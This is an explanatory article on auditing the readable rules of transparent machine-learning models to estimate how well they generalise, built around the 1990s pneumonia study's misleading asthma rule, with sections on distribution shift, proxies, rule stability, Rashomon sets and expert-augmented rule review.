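# Auditing the learned rules of a transparent model to estimate how it will generalise beyond its test data

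## Why a good test score can hide a bad rule

A machine-learning model turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. A computer program builds the model from past cases with known outcomes. Developers usually judge the model by its test score, which is how often it correctly predicts the outcomes of past cases held back from training. The score holds for cases like those, but the model may do much worse when it is used in another hospital, in a later year, or for a decision that people made without a model when the data were collected.

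For some models, the rules themselves provide further evidence. A transparent model makes decisions entirely through parts a person can read, such as if-then conditions, or curves that each show the effect of one feature (a recorded fact such as age). Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* gives the decision tree, which works like a flowchart, as a basic example. Each readable part counts as a rule, and an audit is a systematic human review of a model's rules to judge which of them will hold on new data. The standard example of why such a review is useful comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia.

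### The asthma rule

Physicians and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, partly to save money. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care. For the main comparison of methods, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 features, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients had died. The team built eight models on a random 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight had error rates within one percentage point of each other, and fewer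 than 1.5% of the patients had died among the roughly 30% that each model rated safest.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the eight methods, which produced if-then rules. One program generated many rules, such as "low risk" for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5, and "high risk" for a systolic blood pressure under 60. A second program then chose a subset, penalising a low-risk label for a patient who died far more heavily than a high-risk label for a survivor. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients labelled low-risk. With the penalty at thirty to one, the rules met that target on 4,352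 test patients who had not been used to build them. They labelled 1,521 of these patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died.

On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's papers of 1995 and 1997 do not mention this rule, but Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, described it two decades later, first in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana said the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once,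 some straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it would have sent home patients like those whom prompt hospital care had kept alive. The explanation that prompt care saved these patients is a clinical judgement. The 2015 paper states it as fact, but in his talk Caruana quotes the doctors as saying "probably", and none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received.

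The asthma rule also led the team to reject a model with a better score. On one data set, a neural network, whose many weights nobody can read as rules, had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team judged the network too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression. They assumed that the network had also learned to score patients with asthma as low-risk, and they knew several ways to repair that, but they worried about what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also have received aggressive treatment and therefore come out as low-risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern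 too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change.

### Why the test patients could not expose it

Developers build a model from training data and score it on test data, which they hold back. The pneumonia study split its patients between the two at random. If the 78 hospitals rushed asthmatics into intensive care, they did so for the asthmatics in both sets, so a rule that rated asthmatics as lower risk made good predictions about the test patients too. Removing the rule would, if anything, have made the test score worse.

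More data of the same sort would not have helped. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of increasing size. The error rate stopped falling noticeably at about 3,000 patients, and they had more than three times that many.

The problem was the target setting, which is the place, time or population in which people will use the model. Here it was the moment before admission, when a doctor needs to know how a patient would fare at home, but nobody in either pile had stayed at home. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe this as confusing two questions. The data could be used to estimate how likely a patient is to survive with the usual inpatient care, but the users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive without it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk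 assessment*, call the first quantity a risk "under current care" and point out that this risk may be low because current care is good.

The original researchers knew about the gap. Ambrosino and colleagues listed it as a limitation, and the 1997 paper states the assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. The ideal remedy was a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but the team ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been assigned to home. The caveat covered patients in general and gave readers nothing specific to check, whereas the asthma rule showed the team a particular group for whom the assumption looked false.

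An external test set, meaning labelled cases from another site or period, might not have caught the problem either. If other hospitals also treat asthmatics early and aggressively, the same pattern will appear in their records. A similar pattern appeared decades later with another lung infection. The meta-analysis *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled studies of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in Spain and found that asthmatics had 0.73 times the odds of death of other patients. That figure does not explain the association, but it suggests that such an association can hold across different groups of inpatients and still be no guide to who can stay at home.

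*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that, even after a model goes into use, it can keep a good score for separating high-risk from low-risk patients while decisions based on it harm some of them. For example, a model may predict poor outcomes for one group, leading doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped. The group then does badly, which makes the prediction look right.

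### What the curves of 2015 showed

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split, and fitted an additive model. The model sums 46 curves, one for each feature, and 10 terms for pairs of features. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods whose workings are hard to read. The differences are small, but on this problem using a model that people could read did not reduce accuracy.

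Most of the model's curves agreed with medical knowledge. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as did a temperature above 40.5°C or a breathing rate above 28 a minute. One pair term showed an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The predicted risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer.

The asthma effect appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. In the 2017 talk, Caruana added heart disease to the list. Nobody had noticed these other effects in the 1990s because the rule learner had not produced rules about them. The 2015 paper suggests that earlier and more aggressive care may explain them, as with asthma, but presents this only as a suspicion that needed further investigation.

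Other oddities came from how the data were recorded. The curve for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates and no variation between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database used zero for any value that was normal or missing, and 91% of the patients had a zero. A table note in the 1997 paper had described this coding eighteen years earlier, but the curve showed its effect on the model, which is harder to foresee from a note.

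The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the missing test is a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it tracks something else, in this case a doctor's impression of the patient. The link would not hold in a hospital that tests everyone on arrival. Even this example is uncertain, since a zero may also stand for a normal result. Lasko and colleagues expect such proxies to be common in hospital records, where a model can use the day a laboratory ran a test or the identity of the doctor who ordered it. They do not think it sensible to remove them all. Radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why, and a model without this information would probably predict less well.

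The model's predicted risk also varied with age. It was flat up to 50, rose slowly to 66 and then steeply, with small jumps at 67 and 86, and fell again above 100. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, described the fall as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95". The 2015 paper attributes it to mild overfitting, which means that the model had fitted chance variation among the very few patients of that age. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance. The one at 86 might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an artefact. Whatever its cause, the jump at 86 can be substantial. In a later pneumonia model of the same type, which *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) examines, the predicted likelihood of death goes up by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. But smoothing away all the detail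 in the curves would lose real information, because the AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues replaced the exact values of age and the other continuous features with ranges drawn up by medical experts.

The researchers advised against reading the curves as causal effects, because each curve depends on which other features are in the model. A bump may come from overfitting, a correlation or interaction with another feature, something nobody measured, or a real event in people's lives, and they could not yet tell which. People may still read a model causally despite such a warning. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million British adults, that estimated a lower risk for current smokers than for non-smokers. Its developers warned against a causal reading, but France still nearly left smokers out of its shielding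 policy.

Confounding and mediation can both lie behind a misleading rule, and they are easy to mix up. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the hospitals' treatment policy in the asthma case a confounding factor. Strictly, a confounder is an unlisted factor that affects both a feature and the outcome, and so produces a misleading link between them. Patients received intensive care because they had asthma, which makes the care a mediator, a step between the feature and the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues give a better example of confounding, a New Zealand model of heart disease built on data from over 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. For the same woman without the medication, it predicts 8%. The medication itself most likely does not raise the risk. Earlier episodes of high blood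 pressure, which the model does not include, had led doctors to prescribe it and had also raised the risk.

An auditor has to find out whether the people who take the tablets in the new place have the same hidden history, and whether the new place provides the same care for asthma.

### Two ways in which new data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data from the target setting. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) distinguishes changes in which cases occur (covariate shift), in how features relate to outcomes (concept shift), and in how common each outcome is. The difference between the first two matters most for an audit, as an example with invented numbers will show.

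Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients under 70 and 80% of patients over 70. In the hospital that supplied the data, 80 in every 100 patients are under 70. The model is right about 76 of those 80 and 16 of the other 20, so its test score is 92%. A second hospital has the same kinds of patient, but only 20 in every 100 are under 70. There the model is right about 19 of the 20 younger patients and 64 of the 80 older ones, so its score is 83%. The score falls because the age mix is different, although no rule has become false. Anyone who knew the second hospital's age mix could have calculated the lower score from the original test data.

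Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, and 50 of the first group and 110 of the second die. A model that predicts death rates of 5% and 11% is exactly right. Suppose also that if they were all at home instead, 200 of the patients with asthma and 120 of the others would die. The patients and their mix are unchanged, but the model still predicts 50 deaths among those with asthma instead of 200, and it ranks the group at higher risk as the safer one. No reweighting of the hospital records will produce the figure of 200, because they contain no information about how many of these patients would die at home.

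*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of the second kind of shift, a changed relation, is ill-defined and cannot be estimated where the two data sets do not overlap. The paper proposes a replacement that can be estimated from samples. The pneumonia records are an extreme case of missing overlap, since they contain no patients at home for comparison.

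### What reading a rule adds

A test score shows that a pattern predicts well, but to judge whether it will keep doing so, developers need to know why the pattern exists. In the asthma case, the doctors knew why, or had a good idea, because they knew how hospitals handle asthmatics. But no one had reason to ask them until the rule was there to read.

Whether to remove the asthma effect depends on how the model will be used. Caruana remarks that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs under existing care should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate, and that only a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to remove it. He thinks deleting the asthma feature from the data would not solve the problem, because other features, such as wheezing, could then carry part of the same pattern, and there would be no asthma curve to inspect or correct.

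Caruana and colleagues suggest correcting the asthma effect by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* sets it to average risk and concedes that this is a conservative edit, since asthmatics arguably belong above the average. The inpatient records can't show how far above. Lasko and colleagues object to editing the model this way. They grant that the readable model was useful for revealing the problem, but they say that changing the odd-looking weights leaves a model built for the wrong question. They seem to be right about the repair. Every patient in those records had hospital care, so that care contributes to some degree to every low predicted risk, including those no doctor would find surprising.

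Reading a model's rules can reveal a pattern that depends on local practice, and someone who knows the practice can explain it, but only data from the target setting can show how patients fare there. Some data came closer to that setting. Between 1991 and 1994, a separate study enrolled 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home, and checked how they were after 30 days. Cooper and colleagues published models built on those records in 2005. However, doctors had still chosen who went home, and an asthmatic sent home is likely to have looked well. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that such records can be used to predict what happens under a different treatment only if no unknown variable influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The 1997 paper had proposed a way around this without randomly assigning patients, which was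 to give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

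## Putting the rules into readable form and checking them against the data

The rule "If the patient is over 80, the risk is higher" means different things in different types of transparent model, so an auditor has to know how a model uses its rules before judging any of them. The auditor can then run several checks on the data that require no domain expertise, and discard weak rules before an expert spends time on them.

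### Rules in a fixed order

A decision list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. As Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) explain in *RuleMatrix*, the computer goes down the list and uses the first rule whose condition the case meets, so a rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. Here is an invented list for pneumonia:

1. If the patient takes more than 40 breaths a minute, high risk.
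2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 50, low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the temperature is above 40.5°C, high risk.
4. Otherwise, low risk.

Rule 3 covers only patients aged 50 or over who take at most 40 breaths a minute, although it reads as a rule about fever in general. A 30-year-old with a temperature of 41°C is classed as low-risk. An auditor should therefore write out each rule's full condition, including the requirement that no earlier rule applied, and count only the cases that reach the rule. Deleting a rule also changes which people the later rules cover, because its cases pass down to them.

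### Rules that overlap and add up

In a rule ensemble, the order of the rules does not matter. Every rule contributes to the prediction, and one case may meet the conditions of many rules. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with seven rules, built from the records of 887 Titanic passengers. Each rule gives one survival rate for passengers who meet its condition and another for those who do not, and the model averages the seven rates. One rule gives 95% for women in first or second class. For a first-class woman who paid more than £10.50 and had no parents or children on board, the other six rules give between 35% and 74%, and the average of all seven is 64%. Reading the 95% as the model's prediction for her would overstate it by 31 percentage points.

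The best-known method for building larger ensembles is RuleFit, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It works as follows.

1. The program fits a small decision tree to a random part of the training data. It then fits another tree that partly corrects the errors of the first, and so on. This is called boosting. In their main comparison, Friedman and Popescu used 500 trees with six end points each.
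2. It turns the paths through the trees into rules. To reach any point below the top of a tree, a case must pass a series of tests, and the program joins these with "and". One of the paper's examples is "aged 18 to 33, single or living together unmarried, and renting", which raises the odds that a person goes to bars and night clubs. A tree with *t* end points gives 2(*t* − 1) rules, so 500 trees with six end points give 5,000.
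3. It gives each case a 1 for every rule whose condition it meets and a 0 for every other rule.
4. It chooses a weight for each rule with a method called the lasso, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

The finished model is a weighted sum:

F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖ rₖ(x)

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if case x meets the condition of rule k and 0 if it does not, and aₖ is the weight of the rule. The lasso picks the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

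Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σ |aₖ|

The first part adds up the prediction errors over the training cases. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so a rule stays in only if it reduces the errors by more than its penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and the program chooses it by trying different values on cases kept out of the fitting. Typically about 10% of the rules remain. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used RuleFit to predict deaths among intensive care patients from 24,508 records, and the lasso cut about 2,000 candidate rules to 126.

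A rule's weight is how much it adds to the score when all the other rules stay the same. This can differ a good deal from the death rate among the patients the rule covers. Suppose a rule for patients over 70 already adds 0.6 to the score. A second rule, for patients over 80, might have a weight of only 0.1, even though patients over 80 die twice as often as the average patient. A reviewer who sees only the small weight may think the model treats extreme age as harmless, so it is safer to show the weight and the group's observed death rate together.

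### Curves on the log-odds scale

The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 is an additive model, and so is the popular explainable boosting machine. The formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features, shown as a coloured map. The program fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The 10 pairs in the pneumonia model came from 1,035 possible pairs.

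The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the model adds its terms on that scale. A probability of 50% is 0 in log odds, and 10% is about −2.2. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One point would raise a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 23%, or from 0.7% to 1.8%.

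Caruana and colleagues shift every curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero. Otherwise the height of a curve would be arbitrary, because adding a point to the whole age curve and subtracting a point from the whole temperature curve would leave every prediction unchanged. After centring, a value above zero means higher than average risk, and a value below zero means lower than average risk. The constant β₀ then makes the average predicted probability match the observed death rate, and an editor can delete a curve without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

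The zero line marks the average score among the training patients, though. In a hospital where most patients are over 80, the age scores would average well above zero, and a reviewer there who took zero to mean "typical of our patients" would misread the curve.

### Showing a rule to a reviewer

A condition such as "age at most 73.65" gives a group's upper age limit but doesn't describe the patients in it. Gennatas and colleagues therefore converted each condition into a typical value with a range. For one of their rules, the screen showed the age as 56 (16 to 74), and a second row showed the typical value and range for the whole sample. Reviewers could see that the group was mostly middle-aged and how it differed from other patients.

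Caruana and colleagues recommend accompanying each curve with a histogram of how many patients have each value of the feature. The histogram shows where the curve has hardly any data behind it, and it can also expose values that nobody measured. In the intensive care records, 54% of patients had no value for the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. Gennatas and colleagues filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. RuleFit then produced rules with cut-offs at about 337 and 342, just above the filled-in value, so these rules largely separated patients who had a measurement from those who had none. About 60% of the measured patients were on a breathing tube, against about 6% of the others. Disagreement from clinicians brought this to light, but a tall spike in a histogram just below the cut-off would also have been a good reason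 to look.

Error bars show how far a curve moves when the data change a little. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues refitted the curves on 100 random resamples of the training patients and drew bars one standard deviation either side. The bars are fairly short around the jump in risk at age 67, so the jump may be real, but they are long around the fall after 100. The researchers chose a wide bar because this kind of resampling is known to understate the uncertainty.

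The order of the rules also matters when there are many. Caruana and colleagues advise keeping terms in the groups experts are used to, such as laboratory results, when a model has fewer than about 50 terms. When it has more, they sort the terms by importance. They suggest several measures of importance, including the fall in AUC when a term is removed and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient, but consider no single measure best.

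Friedman and Popescu measure the importance of a rule as

Iₖ = |aₖ| √(sₖ(1 − sₖ))

where sₖ is the support, the share of training cases that meet the condition. Consider a rule with a weight of 1.0 that covers 2% of patients, and another with a weight of 0.4 that covers half of them. Their importances are 0.14 and 0.20, so the second comes higher on the list, although the first changes the score of its patients far more. For an audit this can be the wrong way round. A group that was rare in the old data may be common in the target setting, and a reviewer who gives up halfway down the list will never see its rule. Sorting by the largest effect on any patient avoids the problem, at the price of putting many flimsy rules near the top.

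### When there are too many rules to read

Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, treats about 20 rules as the most that people can audit by hand. Bénard and colleagues stop at 25 and call the figure arbitrary. Caruana and colleagues would show every term of a model with fewer than 100. The 15 clinicians who reviewed the intensive care rules took 41 minutes on average to get through all 126, or about 20 seconds per rule. That is enough time for a quick opinion on whether a group is at high risk, but hardly enough to work out where a pattern came from.

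Some models far exceed all of these limits. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmissions from 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. It had 4,456 terms, and they showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Reviewing single patients this way is manageable, since fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. But it is a weak audit, because it can reveal a harmful rule only if the rule applies to one of the chosen patients.

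Another approach is to filter the rules. Ming and colleagues found that lists can run to a few hundred rules, so their tool hides those that cover few cases (low support) or separate the outcomes poorly (low confidence). It puts the rest in a grid with one row per rule and one column per feature, which makes it easy to find every condition on, say, age. However, the hidden rules still affect predictions. The tool also has a different purpose from an audit of a transparent model, because its list imitates another model, such as a neural network, and the imitation can be wrong in places.

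Developers can instead build a shorter model from the start. SIRUS, a method by Bénard and colleagues, grows many random trees and keeps only the rules that appear most often. On records of 1,567 semiconductor products with 590 sensor readings each, it reached an AUC of 0.70 with six rules. A random forest, which averages many trees and is practically unreadable, reached 0.71. The gap was larger on a data set of junk e-mail, where SIRUS reached 0.93 and the forest 0.99.

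### Counting the cases behind a rule

Suppose a rule picks out 40 patients, of whom 2 died. The death rate is 5%, which looks low beside an average of 11%. But with so few deaths, the true rate for such patients could be quite different. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p among n cases, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 deaths in 40 it runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%. The average of 11% lies inside, so these patients may not be at lower risk at all. With 20 deaths in 400 the rate is again 5%, but the interval is 3.3% to 7.6%, and the difference from the average is much harder to put down to luck. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), behaves badly with small counts. For 2 deaths in 40 its lower end is below zero.

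The interval is just as useful for a group in which nobody died. If 40 patients all survived, the upper end is still almost 9%.

Such a calculation assumes that someone chose the group before looking at the deaths, but a rule-learning program searches through thousands of groups for the ones with striking outcomes. Suppose 5,000 candidate rules each cover 40 patients, and the true death rate in every group is 11%, so no rule picks out patients whose risk differs from the rest. By luck alone, more than 800 of the groups will have two deaths or fewer, and about 47 will have none. A program that keeps the most striking groups will keep many of these.

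The number of possible rules grows very fast with their length. In an example from Bénard and colleagues, with 100 features and ten possible cut-off points for each, there are about a thousand rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three. A long rule that performs well therefore deserves more suspicion than a short one that performs equally well.

*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) describes a related problem in RuleFit, which uses the same data to make the rules and to set their weights. Each rule has already been built to fit about two thirds of the data, so its weight looks more certain than it is. The paper's method adds random noise to the outcomes before generating the rules. An auditor who receives a finished model can more simply recount every rule on the test cases, which were not used to build it. If a rule's 5%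 was due to luck, its rate on the test cases will usually be closer to 11%. Even then, about six of 126 intervals at the 95% level will miss the true rate by chance.

### Retraining the model

A rule that reflects a real pattern should reappear when the model is retrained on slightly different data, but many learned rules do not. According to Bénard and colleagues, randomly removing 2% or 3% of the training data can give a decision tree a quite different structure.

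To measure this, they retrained several methods on 19 public data sets, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and compared the resulting lists of rules in pairs. The score is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in the two lists. Two lists of ten rules with four in common score 0.4. Depending on the data set, RuleFit scored between 0.09 and 0.69, and SIRUS between 0.55 and 0.87. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes and also reports shorter, more stable lists than other rule methods at similar accuracy.

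These scores probably overstate how stable the rules are, because any two of the retrained models shared eight ninths of their training cases. A completely new sample would probably change the rules more. The scores can also understate stability, because they count "over 65" and "over 66" as different rules even though they cover nearly the same people. Bénard and colleagues had to restrict the cut-offs to ten steps per feature to make a fair comparison, because two independent samples would otherwise almost never produce exactly the same cut-off, and every tree-based method would score close to zero. It makes more sense for an auditor to check whether the retrained model still treats the same patients in the same way than whether its rules are worded the same.

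More stable rules can be less accurate. Liu built sets of nine rules on five different splits of a data set about galaxies. With SIRUS, two rules appeared in all five sets, and the rules accounted for 74% of the variation in new data. With RuleFit, the rules accounted for 85%, but none appeared in all five sets. Liu's own method, MOSS, selects rules that are both frequent and accurate. With MOSS, four rules appeared in all five sets, and the rules accounted for 83% of the variation, so on these data most of the conflict between stability and accuracy came from the choice of method.

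Retraining exposes rules that the model learned by chance, but it does not expose a pattern that is real in the data and absent elsewhere. The asthma effect, for example, appeared with three different methods.

### Comparing years and sites

For patterns of that kind, an auditor can check whether a rule's effect stays the same across places or years. This check is based on a method called invariant prediction. If a model uses the direct causes of an outcome, and nothing else about how the outcome arises has changed, the relation between those causes and the outcome should be the same in every setting. A proxy's relation to the outcome may change between settings. The full method tries many sets of features and keeps those whose relation to the outcome shows no detectable change. In a simpler version, an auditor estimates each rule's effect separately for each site or year and checks whether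 the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a model rates patients as low-risk when they have no blood test on record. At one hospital, doctors skip the test for people who look well, and 30 of 1,000 untested patients die, compared with 100 of 1,000 tested ones. At a second hospital, patients go untested only when the laboratory is closed, and 95 of 1,000 untested patients die, compared with 100 of 1,000 tested ones. The rule works at the first hospital but is nearly useless at the second, yet the pooled data would show a moderate, credible-looking effect.

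Comparing a rule across sites takes a lot of data. The 78 hospitals in the pneumonia study supplied only about 180 patients and 20 deaths each, and only some of those patients had asthma. A hospital-by-hospital comparison would have produced mostly noise, so an auditor would have had to combine hospitals into larger groups. Disagreement between sites is also more informative than agreement, because all the sites may share the practice behind a misleading rule, as they may have done with asthma.

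When a rule's effect changes, the cause may be the patients, their care or the records. Gennatas and colleagues had data that could help to distinguish these causes. Their intensive care records came from a single hospital and covered 2001 to 2008. The database's maintainers later rebuilt many of the values from the raw data, which produced a second version of the same patients' records with a visibly different distribution of heart rates. If a rule's effect differs between the two versions, the cause must be the records, because the patients and their care are the same. A third dataset covered new patients from 2008 to 2012, but the hospital changed its record software in 2008, so any difference there could come from the patients, their treatment or the software.

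### Other models that fit the data equally well

An audit examines one model, but the same data usually allow many others that predict about as well with different rules. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as

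R(ε) = { f : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }

Here obj is the quantity to minimise in training, usually the error plus a penalty for complexity, and f̂ is the best model of the chosen type. The set contains every model of that type whose obj is within a small margin ε of f̂'s, typically a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy.

Such models exist because features overlap. Suppose that nearly everyone over 65 in the training data is retired and nearly everyone younger is working. A rule about age and a rule about retirement will pick out almost the same people and score almost the same, so the data give no good reason to prefer either. In a country where people retire at 58, the two rules would give different results for everyone between 58 and 65.

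*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 yes-or-no features allow 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with at most four tests in a row. Even so, decision trees are one of the few types of model for which a program can list the whole Rashomon set. The method in *ArborEnum* does this without first grouping features such as age into a few coarse bands, a shortcut that can miss many good trees and even some important features. On one banking data set, producing the exact list took almost six hours, while an approximate version took six seconds.

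Models that agree on familiar data can disagree on new data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows this clearly, though in programs that choose a series of actions rather than in rule models. Five of these programs behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete, but with six to ten jobs they behaved differently and succeeded at different rates. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that the share of cases on which two models agree can change arbitrarily when the mix of cases changes, even if neither model changes.

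Test scores are not enough to decide which model to trust. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical imaging networks, models that did well on one held-out set often did poorly on another.

An auditor's approval therefore applies to one fitted model and lapses when the developers retrain it. Bénard and colleagues note that even running RuleFit a second time on the same data produces quite a different list of rules. But the Rashomon set is useful when an audit finds a bad rule, because there may be an equally accurate model without it. Hsu and colleagues suggest that institutions keep several near-best models and switch when one turns out to have a fault. They also find that near-best models stay near-best when the data change slightly, but this does not cover a move from hospital patients to people at home. The replacement model needs an audit too,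 since it may have picked up the same pattern through another feature.

Averaging several near-best models makes predictions steadier. On a home-loan dataset, *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) found that this cut the average instability of predictions from 0.041 to 0.005 when some training cases were left out. A reviewer would then have to read the rules of all the averaged models.

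### Why a rule may fail to carry over

The checks above detect some causes of failure much better than others. Treatment effects are the hardest to detect, because the records may contain no untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

| Reason | How it produces a misleading rule | Example | Check that needs no expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The group is small, or the program picked it from thousands of candidates | Pneumonia risk appears to fall after age 100 | Recount on test cases; retrain on resampled data |
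| Coding of missing values | A filled-in value marks the patients nobody measured | Cut-offs just above the average used to fill in missing oxygen ratios | Look for spikes in the histogram; recount without the filled-in cases |
| Treatment effects | Good care lowers the risk of the group that receives it | Asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients | Compare sites that treat the group differently, if there are any |
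| Proxies | The feature tracks something the data do not record | A missing blood test stands for a doctor's impression that the patient is well | Compare the rule's effect across sites and years |
| Changed measurement | New software, equipment or coding alters the recorded values | Heart rates differ between two versions of the same intensive care records | Compare the distribution of each feature in the old and new data |

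## Asking experts which rules should hold

The doctors in the pneumonia project explained the asthma rule because someone happened to ask them about it. Checks on the data could not have explained it. Gennatas and colleagues made such questions routine in a method called expert-augmented machine learning, in which a panel of experts rates every rule and a program measures how far the ratings differ from the data.

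### From ratings to a list of suspects

The method starts with a finished rule ensemble built with RuleFit, in which each rule defines a group of patients.

1. Each expert sees a description of the group beside a description of the whole sample, and rates the group's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". The screen does not show how many of the group died.
2. The program averages the ratings for each rule and ranks the rules by expert-rated risk.
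3. It ranks the same rules by the death rate in the data.
4. It subtracts the expert rank from the data rank and divides the result by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much the experts differed among themselves.

As a formula, the score of rule k is

dₖ = (Oₖ − Eₖ) / σₖ

where Oₖ is the rule's rank by observed risk, Eₖ is its rank by expert rating and σₖ is the standard deviation. A score far from zero marks a suspect.

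Hiding the death rate from the experts keeps their answers independent of the data. Doctors who already know that asthmatics died less often can usually think of a reason why. Without that knowledge, they would probably rate asthmatics as high-risk, which would put the asthma rule near the top of the list of suspect rules.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the method to predict when children in intensive care could safely come off a breathing tube. They ranked 46 rules from the lowest chance of success to the highest. Children who matched Rule 45 had the lowest success rate in the data, so the rule's data rank was 1. The experts thought these children had a very good chance and put the rule at rank 43. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.65, so the rule's score is (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65.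 A negative score means that the group ranked lower in the data than in the experts' judgement. All the other rules scored between −38 and 38.

Dividing the gap between the ranks by the standard deviation of the experts' ratings can change which rules look most suspect. One rule had a data rank of 11 and an expert rank of 33, a gap of 22 places, but the experts disagreed widely about it (standard deviation 1.06), so it scored about −21. Rule 40 had a gap of only 15 places, from 17 to 32, but the experts were nearly unanimous (0.41), so it scored about −37. They agreed that the group's chances were no different from the average child's, which put the rule at rank 32 because they had rated most of the other groups lower. Digitale and colleagues take this neutral rating as a sign that the rule may rest on an artefact, but it could also mean that the experts had no opinion.

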